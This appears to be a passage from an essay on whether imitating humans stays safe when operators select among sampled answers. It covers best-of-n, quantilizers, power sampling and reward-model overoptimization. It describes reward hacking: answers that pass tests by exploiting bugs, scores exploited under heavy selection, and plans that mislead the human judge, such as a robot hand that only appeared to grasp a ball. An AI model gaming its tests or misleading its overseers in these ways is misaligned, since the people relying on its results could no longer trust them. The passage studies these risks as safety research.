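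Sampling until success takes $1/b(A)$ draws on average, so an operator who wants a one-in-a-billion answer needs about a billion draws. If she instead asks the model for a one-in-a-billion answer, her request is no longer than an ordinary one, and the model answers it in a single draw. Her budget then no longer limits the optimization pressure, and she may not notice how much she has applied.

Setting a high standard for samples also changes who is likely to have written the ones that pass. Suppose one engineer in a thousand is brilliant and always wins a prize, one in ten thousand is a cheat who always wins it by fraud, and everyone else wins once in 100,000 attempts. If a plan wins the prize, there is a 90% chance that a brilliant engineer wrote it and a 9% chance that a cheat did. Each is about 900 times more likely than before the plan was known to have won. *Conditioning Predictive Models*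 (2023), a study of how to use predictors safely, argues more generally that asking for more means conditioning on something less likely, which increases the risk.

If an imitator of one engineer is told to do excellent work, it responds as she would to the same request from an employer, perhaps by checking her sums twice, so the probability ratio is still 1. Conditioning on excellent work instead assumes that the result is excellent, whatever the cause, and she may be able to achieve that only by luck.

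### What selection can't find

Choosing the best of $n$ samples makes any given answer at most $n$ times as likely, and this limit applies to breakthroughs as well as disasters. If the engineer would think of a new kind of pump once in a trillion answers, the best of a million samples will contain that idea at most one time in a million.

Researchers measure this limit by coverage, the share of a set of problems that at least one of $n$ samples solves. If a single sample solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ does is

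$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each sample independently has probability $p$ of success, the operator needs about $3/p$ samples to be 95% sure of at least one success. That is 30 samples for an answer the model produces one time in ten, and three billion for one it produces one time in a billion. Harder problems need more samples, so coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, usually rises gradually as the number of samples grows.

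The best-known measurements are now two years old and come from much weaker models than today's. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from models of many sizes. On competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best published single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct had been trained to follow instructions, so it was not a pure imitator.

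Selection could also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80, while a single attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, solved 26.7% for $51.

In the same experiments, more samples did not always help. Brown and colleagues tried eight models from Pythia, a family of base models with little programming in their training data, and none solved any of the competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. On mathematics, however, a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of the problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. A problem counted as solved if any sample ended with the right number, so some of the successes may be lucky guesses.

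Coverage measures the share of problems an operator could solve with a perfect way of scoring samples. With real scoring methods, the share is much lower. On the mathematics problems, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then used voting, a reward model and a combination of the two to choose one answer per problem without looking at the solutions. The largest improvement from the extra 9,900 samples was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly. The extra samples included rare correct answers, but neither voting nor the reward model could reliably pick them out.

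Even objective tests are sometimes wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the software faults had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. Of the 122 programming problems they checked, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. These errors can hide good answers. A test that passes bad answers is more dangerous, because a longer search is more likely to find a bad answer that passes.

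### Base models against reward-trained models

If reward training mostly makes a base model's rarer right answers more common, selection could have the same effect wherever a good test exists. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the coverage (the share of problems with at least one right sample) of base models with that of versions rewarded for answers that a program could check. The rewarded versions did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its rewarded version by about 9 percentage points at 128 samples.

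Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one sample contained sound reasoning. The researchers also found that coverage at 256 samples fell during training, while single-sample accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. Their programming and visual tests showed the same pattern, but those tests started from models that had already received further training, so only the mathematics results compare pure predictors with rewarded models.

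Later results are mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a model got right after reward training. Before that training, the model got them all wrong when it always chose its most probable next word, but it solved all 29 within 64 samples. Longer training, however, seemed to add modest improvements beyond changing how often the model found its existing solutions. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model given standard reward training could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and it newly solved 5.4%.

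*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with 1,024 samples per problem, reward training raised one model's coverage of a 30-problem mathematics competition from 23 problems to 25 and lowered another's from 20 to 18. The first model also lost two problems on the previous year's competition. Before reward training, it had solved one of those only once in 1,024 samples and the other three times. Differences this small could easily be chance.

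The strongest evidence against Yue and colleagues comes from *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reward training to a trillion-parameter model. Coverage at 1,024 samples rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-sample accuracy kept rising. On this account, training first lets the model find new solutions and then makes it produce them more reliably. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved.

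At the scales most researchers have tested, an operator could have gotten much of what reward training adds by selecting among samples with a good test. This supports the hope of making an imitator more useful without rewards, but only if the operator has a good test when she asks the question. Reward training needs its test only during training, so the trained model can answer questions that nobody knows how to check, though those answers may not be good.

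Selection can also improve results while staying much closer to imitation. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a small base model on 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. The model solved 10% of the problems with one sample, and at least one of 16 samples was right on 30%. Its reward-trained version solved 19.3% with one sample. Using a perfect test to choose among 16 base-model samples would therefore beat the trained model by more than ten percentage points, without making any answer more than 16 times as likely as it was under the base model.

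Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write its own answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). This affected only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of that gain.

The change is enormous when measured by probability ratios, even though it looks small. The base model gave each inserted token a probability of at most one half, because another token was more likely. A typical answer contained about 250 insertions, which together made that answer at least $2^{250}$ (about $10^{75}$) times more likely. Best-of-$n$ cannot raise any answer's probability that much with a feasible number of samples. It could therefore never reproduce those particular texts, though it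 can find others that reach the right result.

### Selecting by the imitator's own probabilities

An operator with no test could try ranking answers by how probable the imitator itself finds them. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) developed a version of this idea called power sampling, which uses no training, reward or outside check. It aims to draw each complete answer $y$ with probability proportional to

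$$b(y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1,$$

which makes probable answers more probable and rare ones rarer still. They found that $\alpha = 4$ worked best.

Power sampling differs from low temperature, which sharpens the choice of each word separately. Suppose 40% of the engineer's reports are identical and begin with the filter. The other 60% begin with the intake and split equally between two versions. With $\alpha = 4$, power sampling chooses the filter report 61% of the time, because it is the most probable complete report. The equivalent low temperature chooses it only 16% of the time, because more reports begin with the intake.

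Nobody can compute these probabilities for every possible text, so the method approximates them by revising a draft. It writes a block of text, picks a random point, rewrites everything after that point, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing how probable the two versions are. After ten attempts, it adds another block. Karan and Du estimate that a typical answer takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

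Their results came close to those of reward training. The table gives the percentage of problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with one final answer.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 |
| Reward training on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary sampling came from low temperature, which costs nothing extra. Power sampling added about six points in each column.

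Researchers in 2026 disagree about why it works, and to what extent. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that the revision method and its faster successors don't reach the intended distribution with any realistic amount of computation. In practice these methods keep the most probable drafts they find. A simple form of best-of-$n$, which periodically copies the most probable unfinished drafts and drops the others, achieved most of the same gains. Talwar and colleagues also trained a model to match the intended distribution much more closely, but it improved on low temperature only for certain models and tasks.

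Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling beat standard sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 points on competition mathematics for three base models. These gains are smaller than Karan and Du's, partly because the baseline here already used a fairly low temperature. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent improvement, and for one model the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

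Power sampling also failed to widen coverage. With eight attempts at each of 500 competition problems, it solved 400 and standard sampling solved 408. Its higher accuracy came mainly from more reliably solving problems that standard sampling also solved.

A score based on the imitator's own probabilities should do this, since it favours common answers, as a vote does. On the pump question, $\alpha = 4$ raises the chance of cleaning the filter from 60% to 95% and lowers the chance of the redesigned intake from 10% to less than 0.1%. The chance of the disabled cut-off also falls to almost zero.

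## How selection weakens the safety of imitation

Ranking answers by the imitator's own probabilities removes the disabled cut-off, but also the redesigned intake. To find the redesign, the operator needs a score that favours some rare answers over common ones, and such a score may also favour rare answers that do harm. An exact imitator does harm as often as the person it imitates, but once an operator selects among its answers, she can promise only that the rate of harm will be at most some multiple of that person's rate.

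### A limit on hidden costs

Jessica Taylor, lead author on the 2016 research agenda described in the first section, worked out a guarantee of this kind in a paper on quantilizers the same year. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the answers in the base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping the relative probabilities of the answers in that fraction. With $q = 1$ it imitates, and as $q$ shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer.

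Her main result concerns hidden costs, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. Let $c(y) \ge 0$ be the hidden cost of answer $y$, and let $b(y)$ be its probability in the base distribution. The quantilizer divides the probability of each answer in the top fraction by $q$ and gives every other answer zero. (An answer on the boundary gets something in between.) So its probabilities $Q(y)$ never exceed $b(y)/q$, and therefore

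$$\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y b(y)\,c(y).$$

If the AI picks from the top fraction $q$ of samples, the expected hidden harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be if the operator relied on the imitated person. According to *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm on average, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

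The proof needs only the cap on probabilities. Best-of-$n$ has a cap of $n$, so it satisfies the same bound with $q = 1/n$.

Among procedures that raise no answer's probability by more than a factor of $1/q$, the $q$-quantilizer gets the highest average score. It starts with the top-scoring answer, raises its probability as far as the cap allows, moves on to the next, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1. No procedure that breaks the cap can guarantee as little harm, because the hidden harm might come entirely from an answer whose probability it raises by more than $1/q$.

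On the pump question, with a cap of 10 and running hours as the score, the quantilizer recommends the redesign 90% of the time and disables the cut-off 10% of the time, for an average gain of 63 hours. Best-of-ten disables the cut-off about as often, but it cleans the filter 31% of the time and averages only 47 hours. When quality follows a bell curve, the difference in gain is much smaller. A quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ gains 3.4 standard deviations, only slightly more than the best of 1,000. Its KL divergence is about one nat larger, so best-of-$n$ looks better if pressure is measured by KL divergence.

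The more practical advantage is that a quantilizer lets an operator use more computing without adding selection pressure. She can approximate one by drawing 10,000 answers and picking at random among the ten with the highest scores. Any single draw then has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so the cap is 10,000/10, or 1,000. If she draws a million answers and picks among the top thousand, the cap is still 1,000, whereas with best-of-$n$ every extra sample raises it.

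MIRI discusses an old worry that a system aiming for "good enough" might build a maximizer, since that is an excellent way to achieve it. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people rarely would, but how unlikely depends on $q$. If the engineer would answer one question in 10,000 by writing a program that maximizes running hours at any cost, a quantilizer with $q = 0.001$ might do so one time in ten. MIRI also warns that the choice of base distribution is critical, and that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to turn out very well or very badly.

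### One disaster in a million choices

Suppose the engineer would do something disastrous once in a million choices. On a very bad day, say, she would get the pump running again by flushing its waste into the town's drinking water. Suppose also that this restarts the pump faster than anything else, and that the operator scores answers by how fast they restart it. The best of 1,000 samples is the disaster whenever it appears among them, which has a probability of

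$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.001.$$

So the selected answer is disastrous about one time in a thousand. With 100,000 samples the figure is 9.5%, and with a million it is 63%.

Selection raises the chance of disaster by a factor of 1,000 only if the score favours the disaster. If the score is unrelated to it, the chance stays at one in a million however many samples the operator draws, and if the score counts against it, selection makes the disaster rarer. The bound therefore describes the risk under the worst kind of scoring mistake. Operators have some reason to expect that kind of mistake, because dangerous shortcuts are often the fastest way to get a narrow result.

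Whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is acceptable depends on the stakes. If the disaster would do as much harm as a million good repairs do good, the expected harm from the engineer's own choice equals the benefit of one good repair. The expected harm from the best of 1,000 equals the benefit of a thousand good repairs, which is more than any improvement to one pump could provide.

The operator is also unlikely to know the original rate. To be 95% confident that it is no higher than one in a million, she would need to see about three million choices without a disaster. Nobody has records like that for a human engineer. An exact imitator makes it possible in principle, since the operator can draw three million answers from it, but someone has to recognize the disasters among them. If she could do that cheaply, she could simply filter them out. (All of this concerns a single choice.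 The risk is larger when the operator selects again and again.)

### When hidden effects can also be good

Taylor's bound assumes that hidden effects can only be bad. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens without that assumption. He splits the true value of an action into the part the score measures and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part is no worse than $-k$ on average when the human acts. The idea is that a person may forget to write a safety rule into the score but normally follows it herself.

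If hidden effects can only be costs, a quantilizer guarantees an average true value of at least

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{score}] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

Making $q$ smaller raises both terms, so an intermediate amount of selection may be best. Suppose that disabling the cut-off bursts the pump and loses 500 running hours, and that the engineer's other answers have no hidden losses. She suggests disabling the cut-off one time in a hundred, so $k$ is 5 hours.

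| Fraction kept | Average score in hours | Highest average hidden cost | Guaranteed net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 12.9 | 5 | 7.9 |
| 50% | 21.6 | 10 | 11.6 |
| 11% | 62.7 | 45.5 | 17.3 |
| 5% | 66 | 100 | −34 |
| 1% | 90 | 500 | −410 |

Moderate selection more than doubles the guaranteed gain, but slightly too much selection is far worse than none. The operator can compute the second column from samples. To compute the third, she needs $k$, which depends on what she left out of the score. She therefore has to guess $k$, even though the point at which she should stop selecting depends on it.

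The guarantee disappears if hidden effects can be unboundedly good as well as bad. Suppose that whenever the engineer says "I don't know", the factory calls in a specialist, whose visit is worth 1,000 hours on average because he notices other faults. The redesign has a flaw that loses 2,900 hours on average, and the other two answers have no hidden effects. The engineer says "I don't know" 29% of the time and proposes the redesign 10% of the time, so her hidden effects cancel on average. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ never says "I don't know" and proposes the redesign 90% of the time, which loses 2,610 hours on average. If both effects were a million times larger, they would still cancel for the engineer, but the quantilizer would lose a million times as much. Carey proves that in this setting every strategy except pure imitation can do arbitrarily badly.

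Part of the loss comes from selection making some helpful answers rarer, which the cap doesn't prevent. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can't exceed some amount $c$, a weaker guarantee still holds, with a further loss of up to $(1-q)c/q$. In the reverse case he considers, where hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, the better of pure imitation and always taking the top-scoring action has a stronger guarantee than any quantilizer in between.

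For a repair to one isolated pump, it seems reasonable to assume that hidden effects are mostly harmful. This is harder to believe for broader work, because scores miss much of what a decent colleague contributes. She might mention a crack she happened to notice, or ask whether anyone has told the people downstream. Selecting answers by how many hours the pump runs favours answers that discuss only the pump over ones that include such remarks.

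Adding a bonus to the score for resembling human behaviour doesn't help much. Carey points out that a system which picks the action with the best weighted total can still choose one that people almost never take, and all the hidden harm may come from such actions.

### Carey's experiments

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple video games in which the score differed from what he wanted. The results are now mostly of historical interest.

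In Mountain Car, the goal was to drive a car out of a valley to the finish line as fast as possible, but the score measured how far right the car was. In Hopper, the goal was to keep a one-legged robot upright and moving forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. Video Pinball used the ordinary game score, but Carey wanted players to earn it without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces forever and collects points. He had 901 recorded games of Mountain Car, 380 of Video Pinball from a public dataset, and 3,835 of Hopper, which he and a student volunteer played over about four hours. For each quantilizer, he ranked the recorded games by score, kept the top fraction, and trained a small network to imitate the players in those games.

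The reward maximizers all exploited their scores. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in all three games, but only the Hopper quantilizer that kept the top 1% of games clearly beat the imitator. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators. Carey writes in his abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the maximizers but not of the imitators.

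Video Pinball was the only one of the three where the theory gave a guarantee, because trapping the ball can only count against a player. But quantilization did best in Hopper. One likely reason is a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from. An operator with an exact imitator wouldn't have this problem, because she can draw as many new samples as her resources allow.

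### How selection exploits errors in a score

A score that leaves out nothing important can still do damage if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the engineer's redesigns add 40 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and a learned model estimates the hours with random errors that also have a standard deviation of 10. The operator picks the redesign with the highest estimate out of 1,000. On average, the winner's estimate is about 86 hours but it really adds about 63, because redesigns get high estimates partly by being good and partly by being overestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is usually the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

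With errors like these, selection helps the operator less than she expects, but it still helps, and more selection helps more. Rare, large errors have a different effect. Suppose the scores are perfect except that one answer in 10,000 gets the highest possible score for no good reason. The table shows the average true quality of the selected answer, in standard deviations above the engineer's average.

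| Samples | Flawed answers are of average quality | Flawed answers are 10 standard deviations below average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | −4.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0 | −10.0 |

When the operator draws only a few samples, flawed answers are too rare to matter, and she gets most of the gain she expects. When she draws many more, the selected answer is nearly always a flawed one. If flawed answers are of average quality, the answer selected from 100,000 samples is no better than a single sample would have been, and if they are harmful, it is far worse.

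Real scores have errors of every size, so what matters is how quickly large errors become rare. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every $t > 0$,

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(\text{error} > x) = \infty,$$

which means that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the usual reason is that one of them is extreme. Similarly, if quality follows a bell curve and errors are heavy-tailed, a huge score almost always reflects a huge error. With enough samples, the winner's true quality falls back towards the average.

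Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied this problem in reward training and found that a penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve it, because the divergence is an average and a large change to a rare output barely affects it. Suppose a procedure raises the probability of one output from one in a billion to one in a hundred and leaves the rest in proportion. The probability ratio is ten million, but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, less than for the best of two samples. If that output has an enormous mistaken score, it dominates the average score. Best-of-$n$ would need at least ten million samples to raise the probability this much, which is a good reason to measure the danger of selection by the probability ratio.

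### Quality that rises and then falls

The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To avoid the cost of human ratings, the researchers used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models on 90,000 of those comparisons, then selected answers by a proxy's score and scored the selected answers with the gold model. The answers came from versions of GPT-3 that had learned from human demonstrations but not from rewards, so these models were rough imitators of humans.

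The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score from best-of-$n$ followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how fast the errors offset that gain. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The fall is slow relative to the number of samples. If quality peaked at 100 samples, then by the formula it would return to its starting level at about five million.

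Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they tolerated more selection. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers had little effect on where the peak came.

Ordinary random error can't produce the fall. Gao and colleagues show that true quality always rises with the score if quality follows a bell curve and the errors, which must be independent of quality, either follow a bell curve or stay within narrow limits. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any the proxy learned from. If longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, for example, the proxy may reward length without limit, and selection will pick the longest answers. Heavy-tailed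 errors are another possible cause. The two explanations are compatible, since the proxy's largest errors probably occur on unfamiliar answers.

### How much selection a score can support

Taylor's bound also explains how selection can turn a small average error into a large one. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error of a score over the imitator's own answers. A squared error is never negative, so it can replace the hidden cost in the bound. The mean squared error over the answers that best-of-$n$ selects is then at most $n\varepsilon^2$, so the typical error is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score that is typically off by 0.01 may be off by 0.1 for the best of 100 samples and by 1, the whole scale, for the best of 10,000.

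Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, build on the same fact. They compare the selected answer with what a good procedure could have achieved, and bound the shortfall by two terms. The first shrinks roughly as $1/n$, because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second, $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, grows as samples are added. The number of samples that balances the two terms grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, so a score with a tenth of the error supports only about five times as many samples. They also construct cases in which quality falls as fast as the second term allows.

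Their correction, which they call InferenceTimePessimism, works in four steps:

1. Draw $n$ answers and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight equal to its score minus a cutoff, divided by a constant $\beta$ that the operator chooses, or zero if the score is below the cutoff. Set the cutoff so that the weights average 1.
3. Draw a second batch and go through it one answer at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight.
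4. Return the first accepted answer, or one more fresh draw if none is accepted.

The result resembles a quantilizer that prefers the upper part of its top fraction. The largest possible weight, and so the probability ratio, is about the range of the score divided by $\beta$. Drawing more answers brings the procedure closer to its target distribution without changing the target, so the guarantee no longer worsens as $n$ grows. Huang and colleagues prove that no method using the same score can guarantee better results, apart from constant factors. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-$n$ became more accurate at first and then less accurate, while the corrected method kept its gains. But the best value of $\beta$ depends on how wrong the score is, which operators may not know.

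Drawing more samples doesn't always end up lowering quality. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality under best-of-$n$ has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. Quality may therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They describe a rise followed by a fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods, but their theorem allows all four patterns. Which one occurs depends on how the score relates to true quality.

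A single turning point is convenient, because the operator can look for it. Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune, which takes a set of answers with both the cheap score and a trustworthy one and calculates the number of samples at which quality peaks. They apply it to two milder forms of selection as well:

- Soft best-of-$n$ draws $n$ answers and picks one at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with its score.
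- Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers, with an average that the operator sets, and keeps the best. This comes very close to the distribution that reward training with a KL penalty aims for, without any training.

In an artificial test, the score was misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers to one prompt. With around 50 or more samples, a well-tuned soft best-of-$n$ achieved about 10% higher true quality than plain best-of-$n$. Other tests used small reward models trained on a larger model's preferences, as Gao's group had done, sometimes with a quarter of the preferences reversed to mimic disagreement among people. When true quality peaked at some strength of selection, tuning found that peak. When the score always conflicted with true quality, the best setting was no selection.

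HedgeTune's weak point is its reliance on trustworthy scores. It needs to collect only one sample of them, which is practical even when they come from a larger model or a panel of experts, but that sample has to contain the errors that matter. If one answer in a million is disastrous but ranks high on the score used for selection, a calibration set of 10,000 answers will almost certainly miss it, and the calculated peak will be much too high.

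The newest work connects the safe amount of selection to the amount of data behind the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a score that learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers. These involve at most $2M$ different answers, and in their simplified model the comparisons reveal nothing about any others. If a fraction $p$ of answers is relevant to the question at hand, quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the KL divergence is at most $K$, then the gain in true quality is at most

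$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The data can't support any further gain past a divergence of about $\ln(pM)$. The divergence of best-of-$n$ grows like $\ln n$, so the number of samples worth drawing grows roughly in proportion to $pM$, the number of relevant comparisons.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 samples for each of 128 prompts. As the number of comparisons, $M$, grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain closely followed the square root of $\ln M$, even when random noise reversed a third of the preferences. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact form is a little uncertain. Either way, the gain grows slowly. If it were exactly proportional to the square root of $\ln M$, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40%.

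Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Like Gao's group, and Khalaf's group in its test with trained reward models, they used another model as the ground truth. Such results show how a proxy differs from the model it learned from, but not how that model differs from what people want.

### A test, a learned score and an imitated judge

A pass-or-fail test limits selection in a way that other scores don't, because the operator can stop at the first answer that passes. Suppose one answer in ten solves the problem and one in 10,000 passes by cheating, for instance by exploiting a bug in the test. Then about one passing answer in a thousand is a cheat, however many samples the operator is willing to draw. But if the problem is harder, and only one answer in a million solves it while cheats are as common as before, 99% of passing answers are cheats. So a test that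 has worked well for years on routine problems may fail badly on the first problem hard enough to require a long search.

A learned score gives no such stopping point, since another sample can always score a little higher. Its mistakes also persist, so if it overrates long answers, it will do so in every search until somebody retrains it.

An exact imitation of the engineer is a much better judge than a running-hours score, because she knows why the cut-off is there. Suppose an operator draws ten answers, has a second copy of the engineer reject any that look dangerous, and takes the remaining answer with the most running hours. If the second copy misses the danger one time in a hundred, the same rate at which the engineer makes the mistake when writing, the chance of a disabled cut-off is about one in a thousand, a tenth of the engineer's own rate. The redesign is still chosen about 65%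 of the time. Selection can therefore be safer for the operator than plain imitation when the harmful answers are slips that a second look would catch.

The calculation assumes that the two copies make mistakes independently. As with voting, this assumption is reasonable for slips but not for misconceptions, which the copies share.

A harder problem, which Wei Dai raised about searches run by copies, is that some answers cause the judge to make a mistake. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out cases in which people choose an answer that only appears to give them what they want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. An engineer who reads repair plans can be misled in the same way. Among a thousand plans, a few will describe their benefits with unusual confidence or say little about the step that doesn't work. One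 may contain a subtle error that makes the result look wonderful. If the engineer picks the plan that impresses her most, she picks partly for these features, and their influence grows with the number of plans she compares.

Even if every copy of the engineer makes an honest attempt at a plan, the winning plan can be about as misleading as one written to deceive her. The inherited-safety argument relies on the engineer's honesty, which keeps deliberate deception rare among the samples. Her honesty does much less to prevent mistakes that happen to be persuasive, because she can't tell when she is making one.

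The copies may also write differently if their input reveals that they are competing. An engineer who hears that a client will read a thousand proposals and accept one will probably oversell hers, and an exact imitator will do the same. The cap of $n$ still applies, but to a base distribution in which the proposals are already oversold. An operator can avoid this by asking each copy the question without mentioning the others.

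The operator can also give the judge more time with the leading plans, or have other copies look for faults in them. That works as long as finding the flaw in a plan is easier than being taken in by it. This is probably true of pump repairs, and a month's trial will settle any remaining doubt. For a plan whose results nobody will see for decades, the judge's opinion may be the only score. In that case, the operator has no trustworthy second score to find the point where more samples start to do harm.

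## Selection repeated over steps, searches and training rounds

The guarantees for best-of-$n$ and for quantilizers cover a single selection. Most useful work takes many steps, and an operator who selects at every step multiplies the selection pressure.

Suppose a repair plan has 20 steps, and the operator can afford to have the engineer's imitator write 200 steps. She can ask for ten complete plans and keep the best. Or she can ask for ten versions of the first step, keep the best, ask for ten versions of the second step given the first, and continue to the end. In the second case, let $a_t$ be the step she keeps at point $t$, and $h_t$ everything before it. Each selection makes a step at most ten times as likely as it was, so the probability of a whole plan is at most

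$$\prod_{t=1}^{20} 10\, b(a_t \mid h_t) \;=\; 10^{20} \prod_{t=1}^{20} b(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Choosing among ten complete plans can raise the probability of any given plan by a factor of at most 10. Choosing among ten options at each of 20 steps can raise it by a factor of up to $10^{20}$, with about the same amount of computation. The KL divergence from the original distribution can then reach about 28 nats, instead of 1.4.

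Selecting at every step gains much more than selecting among complete plans. Suppose a plan's quality is the sum of 20 independent parts, one per step, and each part follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one running hour. Choosing the best of ten complete plans gains about 7 hours over the average, while choosing the best of ten options at each step gains about 31. To gain 31 hours by comparing complete plans, the operator would need about 200 billion of them.

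### A thousand choices

The engineer who does something disastrous once in a million choices has about a 0.1% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand. If the operator takes the best of 1,000 samples for every choice, and the score favours the disaster, each choice is disastrous about one time in a thousand. Over the thousand choices, the chance of at least one disaster is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1000 \times 1000} \approx 63\%.$$

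The chance of this kind of disaster is the same whether the operator selects at each step or among complete runs. If she draws 1,000 complete runs of a thousand choices each and keeps the best, the chance is again 63%, because a single disastrous step anywhere in the million is enough to get its run selected.

When harm takes a combination of steps, selecting at each step can make it far more likely than selecting among complete plans. Suppose each step of the 20-step plan has a shortcut that saves time, and the engineer takes each shortcut one time in ten. Taking a few is harmless, but taking all 20 will burst the pump. If she decides on each independently, she takes all 20 with probability $10^{-20}$. Choosing the fastest of ten complete plans raises that to at most $10^{-19}$. Choosing the fastest of ten options at each step raises the chance of each shortcut to 65%, so about one plan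 in 5,300 includes all 20.

In practice the engineer would probably stop adding shortcuts if she saw that the plan already contained fifteen, and so would an exact imitator. That makes later shortcuts rarer among the samples, but selecting by score would still pick one even if only one sample in ten contained it.

### Tree search and AlphaGo

Scoring each step means judging unfinished work, which is often hard. In the board game Go, it may be unclear after 40 moves who is winning. Tree search deals with this by trying out continuations and scoring the current move by where they lead.

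AlphaGo, the Go program that came up in the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, is a useful piece of history here because it began with an imitator. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe a network that they trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs. It predicted the human's move correctly 57% of the time. To choose a move, the full program runs thousands of simulated games from the current position. At each position $s$ in a simulation, it follows the move $a$ with the largest value of

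$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

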